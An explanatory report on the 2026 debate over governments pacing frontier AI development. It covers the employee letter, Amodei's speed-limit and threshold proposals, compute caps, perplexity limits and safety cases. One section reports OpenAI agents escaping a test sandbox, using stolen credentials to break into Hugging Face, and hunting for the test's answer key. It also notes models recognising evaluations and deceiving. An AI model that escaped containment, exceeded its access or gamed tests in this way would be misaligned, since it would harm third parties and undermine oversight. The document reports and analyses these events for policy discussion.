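# Should governments set the pace of AI development? The arguments for and against, including regulatory capture and the effect on open-source AI

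## What does it mean for a government to set the pace of AI?

"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. In 2026 those companies include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google DeepMind, Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. Each has largely decided for itself how quickly to train a stronger model. A government would set the pace if it took over part of that decision, through a law or an agreement with other countries that limited how fast the best models could improve. This became an active political question in the second half of 2026, when employees of these companies, and then their heads, asked for measures like these.

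The debate depends on the difference between pacing and a pause, which people often confuse. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities improve while development continues. A pause halts frontier development, either for a fixed time or until someone meets a condition. A city can pace the construction of an apartment block by requiring the crew to let each floor's concrete harden, and to get an inspector's approval, before pouring the next. The building still rises, but more slowly than the crew could manage. The city can also pause construction by posting a stop-work order, which halts all pouring until the city lifts it.

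Restricting the release of a finished model is different from setting the pace of AI development. By July 2026 the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier releases under few clear rules, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Orders like these control who may use an existing model, but they leave the company free to train the next one.

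Much of the urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do it faster. In June Anthropic reported that its Claude models were already writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase. Writing code is a large part of designing a successor, though not all of it. Many researchers worry about this loop combined with misalignment, where a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. A flaw that people would otherwise have had years to find might then pass through several generations of models in much less time.

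Two more terms help explain whom a rule can reach. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers adjusted in training that make the model work, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Open-source AI strictly means models whose developers also publish the code and the information about training data that others need to study and rebuild them, though people also use the term loosely for any open-weight model. Claude and ChatGPT are neither, since the public can use them only through services that the companies control.

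### The letter of 28 July

Shortly before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them an unreleased research system, had broken out of a closed test environment. They reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, then used stolen credentials to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their target was the answer key to the cybersecurity test OpenAI was running on them. According to Nolan, Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without help, and OpenAI worked out only days later that its own test was the source.

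On 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in full the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that society "may need the option to buy time", and that nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier at once. Their only request was that the US government support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

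That is a narrower request than much of the later commentary implied. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now, and they did not specify a speed, a trigger or an agency. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signers he had spoken to "don't want a pause" and wanted the option to slow down later. People who disagree about how bad things are could all sign the statement. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed it and said he did not know whether or when slowing down would be necessary, but wanted a plan for how to do it. His colleague Leo Gao signed because he believed survival depends on a coordinated slowdown. Another OpenAI signatory, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development and should prepare for that too.

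The number of signatures grew quickly. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on the first day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August. Several signers hold very senior posts:

- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of its co-founders
- Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer
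- Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist
- Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind
- Ilya Sutskever, of the company Safe Superintelligence

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz found xAI, by then part of Musk's SpaceX, conspicuously missing.

How much of the workforce is this? Andrew Trask, whose tally thezvi reproduced, estimated the shares on the evening of 28 July:

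| Company | Signatures | Staff, from LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These figures are rough. The denominators come from LinkedIn, where people state their own employer, and Trask got the numerators by searching the text of the letter's website. The head counts include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers, and employees who did not sign may have disagreed, not seen the letter, or preferred to keep quiet. Still, the tally shows that almost half of the early signatures came from Anthropic, and that the signers were a small minority of staff everywhere, though an unusually senior one.

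### From a demand to stop to a plan to slow down

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the day after the letter that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In early August, OpenAI held back the release of its next model, Astra, because its own tests could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top risk tier in its safety policy. Stanciuc (2026), in *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*, called this the first time a major lab had voluntarily delayed a model over cyber risk.

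Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, wanted more than a delayed release. On 10 August he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, quoting their companies' published safety pledges. In 2025, Meta had promised to stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk that it could not mitigate, and OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at a critical threshold until strong safeguards were in place. Sanders said the threshold had been reached, asked all three to pause, and warned that the Senate would act if they did not. OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold.

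The demand became a legislative plan on 3 September, when Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September too. The next day, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws instead urged the companies to pace frontier AI development together, in a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026). They thought this kind of coordination was probably the only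 thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

A week later the head of a frontier company asked for a slowdown in the present tense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. People had floated the idea since 2023, and Amodei thought it made little sense then, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them. He gave two reasons for the change of mind. Recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry, and the Hugging Face incident had shown a swarm of AI agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He was explicit that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

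1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

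Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk also agreed (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the call too, Axios reported in December (*AI leaders beg*). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who wanted rules, accepted that commercial racing makes the risks worse but objected to letting the man who was winning the race decide how to run it.

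### Washington's answer

On 13 September, President Trump told reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that the United States led China in AI, that he meant to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. He called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" in a Truth Social post, which the partisan blogger sundance reproduced in *Vice President JD Vance Comments on AI Frontier Companies Requesting Govt Regulation* (2026). He also said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", in remarks that CBS News carried in *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

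Vice President JD Vance was milder. He acknowledged risks, wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China, and thought Congress and the White House should agree on an approach. But he felt "a little bit weird" about companies begging for regulation and suspected "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). He did not explain this suspicion, but he seemed to think the companies stood to gain. Trump also found their request odd, but for what looks like the opposite reason, since his post warned that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it. Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive.

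The White House instead produced a voluntary pact. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and mentions future laws only vaguely. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei signed and called it "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the matter as settled and said the companies were "accepting responsibility". "Super Intelligence" in the accord's title does not have the meaning Sanders gives it, because Trump ordered federal agencies that same day to use the phrase wherever they had written "AI".

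A second round of proposals came in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) moved from voluntary steps to an outline for legislation. It included a speed limit, which would require developers to wait before using a new model to build its successor. He still thought stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". Sacks dismissed the plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the industry they govern. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

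### Who wants what

By December the participants held roughly five positions, which overlapped. Amodei signed the July letter, which asked only for tools, then called for an actual slowdown, and then signed an accord that leaves the matter to companies. Trump has not ruled out guardrails, but he has refused every request to slow down. Outside government, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Tamay Besiroglu of the AI company Mechanize also reject government limits on the pace of AI.

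| Position | What its holders want from government | One holder |
|---|---|---|
| Halt now | A pause until a regulator has written safety rules, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Bernie Sanders |
| Pace by law | Continued development, with legal limits on its speed | Dario Amodei |
| Prepare the tools only | The means to slow down, and a later decision on whether to use them | Dean Ball |
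| Leave it to companies | Voluntary controls, audits and board oversight | David Sacks |
| Do not slow at all | No brake on development, and a lasting lead over China | Donald Trump |

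## How could a government slow AI development?

Many people now support pacing AI development without having said how it would work. As a result, Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, opponents attack plans that supporters don't hold, and supporters promise benefits that no actual rule would deliver. In his account, the advantage of pacing over a pause is that governments can adjust it, letting development speed up while people are comfortable with security and slowing it when more acceleration would overwhelm society's institutions. He expects governments to try pacing fairly soon, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

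*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes two ways a government could slow AI development. It could reduce an input, such as computing power or the labour of researchers and the AI systems that help them. Or it could require a safeguard that makes the same inputs less productive, such as a ban on models that reason in a form people cannot read. The proposals of autumn 2026 mostly fit this scheme, but they differ greatly in what an inspector would have to measure.

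### Amodei's five principles

The most complete outline of a law is the one in Amodei's November essay. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so a lot would depend on where Congress drew that line, particularly for smaller firms. The outline has five elements, which Parekh describes as follows:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, because an unreleased model can also go wrong or fall into a thief's hands. It discloses serious incidents and shares the sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
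2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or third parties that they license, test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government can block a release or an internal training run.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company admits them. The model here is bank supervision, in which examiners work on site.
4. **A speed limit.** A company waits before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one.
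5. **Pacing the frontier.** An agency blocks the training or deployment of a model that has passed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

Embedded evaluators do not slow AI development by themselves, but the other rules depend on facts that only insiders can see, such as which model the researchers are using and what a training run is for. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has already brought in METR, which measures what AI systems can do, along with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

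Parekh points out that the testing rule and the threshold rule together come close to requiring a licence to train a model. An agency could stop a company from training one at all, even if the danger was not imminent. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process, so that officials don't make such decisions arbitrarily or in secret.

Amodei had also considered a limit on the computing power companies devote to research. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both methods but more "enthusiastic" about blocking models that lack safeguards, because this gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A company that reaches a capability threshold can proceed as soon as its safeguards are good enough, whereas better safeguards would not let it move faster under a computing cap. He suggested that the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could make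 these decisions, but Congress would first have to give it the power.

### The speed limit

The speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, which Amodei treats as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this, and that any company would be reckless to allow it. He wants a waiting period to draw a principled line between the two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the proposed length as "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

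Once a company had a model with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones, it would have to wait two or three months before using that model to make future frontier models more capable. In the meantime, researchers could continue working on their own or with the previous model, and evaluators would have time to learn how the new model behaves before it influenced its successor.

Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, calculated how much delay Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would add. He supposed that the company would lose control of its models after six more generations and that no progress would happen during the waits, so six waits would add 84 days. The same calculation for the proposed law gives 360 to 540 days. Both figures are probably too high, because people and older models would keep working during every wait, and Häggström himself thinks six generations may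 be a gross overestimate.

A company trying to evade the limit would probably start with the definitions. It could improve its models in steps too small to count as "significantly greater", or use an unfinished model before declaring the training complete. It could also relabel other research as safety or security work, which Anthropic exempts from its own wait, because work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too. An inspector would need records of what the new model had been doing and the expertise to interpret them.

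Anthropic's 14-day wait is an experiment that may grow longer, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company adopted it a few weeks after saying it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. It has also postponed pretraining its next models from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wants the time to protect the new model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports this remark.

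Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, after moving dozens in recent months. This may slow the company more than the 14-day wait, because some of its most senior capabilities researchers will no longer work on capabilities. But Anthropic can reverse any of these steps when it likes, which it could not do with a legal limit.

### A cap on computing for research

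Larsen and Dean, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would regulate something more tangible, namely what a company's chips are doing. Their plan begins with disclosure:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with details such as the user, the type of chip and the hours.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that do not.
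3. It publishes the share of computing that goes to each use, and an independent auditor verifies the figures.

A cap then limits the share that may go to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean define this broadly, as any work with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. It includes training stronger models, generating data for them, running experiments on algorithms, and running the AI agents that assist with all of this. Their example shows how a company might disclose its computing before and after moving most of it away from such research:

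| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The small remainder in each column appears to be customer traffic that the company later trains on, which also counts towards capabilities. Most of the freed computing power goes to customers, so the company could keep earning money from its chips while its research slowed.

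Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a runaway rise in AI capabilities, driven by AI systems that improve AI systems. The cap would cut the example company's computing for capabilities research by about three-quarters, and a year seems a short delay for such a large cut. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable regime. They say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

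The estimate assumes a starting date that only a voluntary agreement could now meet, since Congress will not pass such a law within weeks. It also assumes that companies cannot make up for the lost computing with better methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who believes that efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. A cap on computing would not stop those gains, though it would leave less computing for the experiments that produce them. The delay would also shrink if an important developer stayed outside the scheme.

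Another problem with a percentage cap is that the absolute limit rises whenever the company buys more chips. If the company in the example cut capabilities research from 64% of its computing to 15%, it would be using as much computing for that research as before once its total had grown a little more than fourfold. A regulator that wanted a lasting slowdown would have to keep lowering the percentage or set the limit in chip-hours.

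A company could evade the cap by leaving a data centre out of the log or by describing capabilities experiments as something else. Larsen and Dean accept that many cases are hard to classify. They care less about the exact definition than about ensuring that work outside the cap cannot advance capabilities much. They also argue that nearly every other pacing rule would benefit from audited disclosure, because a company could otherwise ignore the rule on any chips it hides. That seems right to me for the speed limit in particular, where compliance depends on how a company uses one model.

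### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. When a regulator requires one, the company has to show that the system is safe, instead of the regulator having to show that it is dangerous. The method is well established in other industries. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring operators of offshore installations to get the regulator's acceptance of a safety case before operating.

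For a frontier model, the company would first make a specific claim, perhaps that the model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon. It would then break the claim into parts and support each with evidence, such as tests in which experts tried and failed to get dangerous help. If the model could give such help, the company would instead have to argue that its safeguards would prevent the harm. Outside reviewers would look for gaps in the argument. If they found no serious gaps, the company could proceed. Otherwise, it would have to improve its safeguards or its evidence and try again. The length of the delay would therefore depend on how hard the safety problem was.

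Amodei's capability thresholds would need something like this, because an agency needs evidence from the company to judge whether safeguards match a model's capabilities. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who also wants frontier developers to have prepared safety cases and tried to break them by the time they first use a model above a certain level.

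The evidence may get weaker when regulators need it most. In the same passage, Pachocki predicts that the main current methods of checking a model's alignment will degrade further, and that models will become more aware of when they are being trained or evaluated. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Companies also choose what to put in their safety cases. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a promise to write a viable safety case is easier to game than a limit on a concrete number (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

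Under a strict regulator, if no company could make a convincing case for models above some level, frontier development would stop at that level until one could. The rule Amodei prefers could therefore lead to a general pause, which he opposes.

### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's proposal starts from perplexity, a number its researchers already track. During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss over a large body of text, so lower perplexity means better predictions.

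OpenAI measures this on internal computer code that it keeps out of training. The loss fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 by the time OpenAI's models began to resolve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of around 50%, but he does not know what those capabilities will be.

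On 22 November he proposed that companies agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The companies would then agree on the next limit. Tenobrus thought such a limit a better measure than computing alone because it would also catch gains from more efficient pretraining.

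Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Companies would pass each threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards, in practice by making a safety case. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September.

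They did not say who would enforce the limits. Parekh found no government role, waiting period or enforcement in the essay, and The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier. The education researcher Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the idea a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a published number would at least let outsiders notice a broken promise. But a government that wanted to use the idea would have to supply the test, the auditor and the penalty itself.

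Nobody can directly compare the companies' current loss figures, because each company measures loss on its own code. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic would look closer to any fixed limit than it was. An auditor could correct for both problems by measuring loss per character on a shared text that no company had trained on.

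Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised a more serious objection on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve. But loss describes a model only at the end of pretraining. The company then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful outputs and teaches it, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Progress at this stage does not show up in the loss at all. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's figures, with scores from Anthropic's internal index of capabilities:

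| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart in capability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below o1 and o3. A loss limit set just below 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

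Kaplan also warned that companies can shift the number by changing how they train or how they format the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover give the extreme example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

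Pachocki had already conceded part of this by listing advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his measure and proposing limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". The two companies therefore disagree less than the exchange suggests. Kaplan wants to track several things together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would be harder to game than loss alone, but regulators would have to decide what to do when the measures gave conflicting results.

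### What US law already allows and requires

No US law yet limits the speed of AI development or caps computing for research. The nearest thing to a frontier AI law is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the act does not let the state delay a training run.

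Federal powers are less settled. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 covers the testing of frontier models. An executive order can direct federal agencies on how to use their existing powers, but only Congress can give them a new power over private training runs. Export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend two models in the summer, govern who may access a model. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence supports outside evaluators, and Amodei presents it as a step toward his own plan, but it relies on the companies to keep their word.

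Amodei wants to strengthen SB 53 and New York's similar law, and intends his principles for states and other countries as well as for Congress. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it should not protect companies from liability for harm. Trump, by contrast, has signed an order to curtail state AI laws. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Senate Democrats are preparing AI legislation. Even so, a federal limit on the pace of AI development would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

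### How the mechanisms compare

In the table below, speed of effect means how soon a rule would slow development after coming into force, and intrusiveness means how much of a company's work outsiders would see or control. The entries are rough judgements because no government has yet tried any of these rules on frontier AI.

| Mechanism | Speed of effect | Intrusiveness | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
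| Embedded evaluators | None by themselves | High: access like an employee's | Easy to confirm that they are there, harder to confirm that they see everything |
| Speed limit of 60 to 90 days | From the next much stronger model | Moderate: controls one use of one model | Hard without usage logs |
| Cap on computing for research | Almost at once, if logging is ready | High: outsiders audit all computing | Moderate: chips are countable, but jobs are hard to classify |
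| Thresholds with safety cases | Only when a model reaches a threshold, then for an unknown time | High: an agency can block training | Hard: depends on expert judgement and reliable tests |
| Perplexity limit | Only when models approach the limit | Low to moderate: an auditor tests the pretrained model | Fairly easy with a shared test, but it misses reinforcement learning |

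## Why ask the government instead of simply slowing down?

Most of the people asking for these rules run the companies that the rules would slow down, or work for them. They already choose what to train and when, so it is fair to ask why they need a law. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI systems are close to automating AI research.
2. Once they do, capabilities may improve faster than safety work and public adaptation can follow.
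3. No company will slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it.
4. Only a government can make all the companies slow down together.

They conclude that governments need the power to set the pace. Someone could accept all four premises and still reject this conclusion because they think delay would do more harm than it would prevent. But most of the early dispute was about the premises.

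### How close is AI research to automation?

One measure of progress towards automation is the length of task that AI can finish without help. METR, the evaluation group now working inside Anthropic, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold rise in a year. If that continued, the horizon would reach nearly seven weeks of a person's work by late 2027.

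The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but systematic errors in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble research. A computer can check the answers to most of them, but not whether someone has chosen a good research direction. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data OpenAI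 and Google had published about their internal work. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

METR has also looked for the effect directly. Between August and October, a small team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, reviewing data on models, computing and staffing and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies'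 models are included. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team had found most informative.

Doubling the pace of overall progress would imply a much larger boost to researchers' labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities depend on computing power and better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery with the same chips takes four times the labour, and tripling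 it takes nine times. Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find and estimates a boost of about tenfold, close to the twelvefold boost that Anthropic staff informally report. She calls this estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on METR's headline figure. If overall progress were only 1.4 times as fast, the same steps would give a boost of roughly threefold before her final allowance.

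The evidence therefore strongly supports a modest form of the first premise, that AI already speeds up AI research considerably. The claim that AI will soon do all of that research is an extrapolation. The trend makes it plausible, but the results on open-ended work are a good reason to doubt it.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The best evidence that safety practice already lags behind capabilities is the July intrusion, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a sandbox, a closed computing environment, to contain them.

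The warnings began two months earlier. In May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software packages. An agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps, using tools. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, but those on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. It took the service offline, made some fixes, and resumed the cybersecurity tests two days later.

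On 8 July agents found another way out. They were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's own timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the often-cited two and a half days covers only the time inside Hugging Face. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the longer figure and notes that Hugging Face later corrected its wording. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

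There is no sign that the AI systems in this incident were trying to do harm. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who worked on its investigation, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had run every destructive cloud command as a simulation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. They pursued that narrow goal across boundaries that their developer thought would hold, and the developer missed several chances to stop them.

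A critic can reply that this calls for better security, which doesn't require slower development. OpenAI says the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. That is a reasonable point about one incident, but OpenAI did not use those guardrails in the test, its staff saw the June alert and let the test continue, and the July fixes held for about a day. In each case, OpenAI seems to have been learning about its models more slowly than the models were changing.

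### What would the extra time be for?

Amodei changed his mind for two reasons, which correspond to the first two premises: the acceleration since roughly this summer and the Hugging Face incident. Together they worry him more than either would alone. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the internet through a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

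He does not claim that current models are about to do this. METR reviewed an August risk report from Anthropic and agreed that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

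Amodei believes that developers could greatly reduce the risk if they spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities. Unlike the models of 2023, today's can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study the faults they want to fix. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the July letter, lists more specific uses for extra time, including better methods for seeing how models work internally, more practice for independent auditors, stronger controls on models, and preparations against biological attacks. Thomas puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%, but describes the number as "very approximate vibes".

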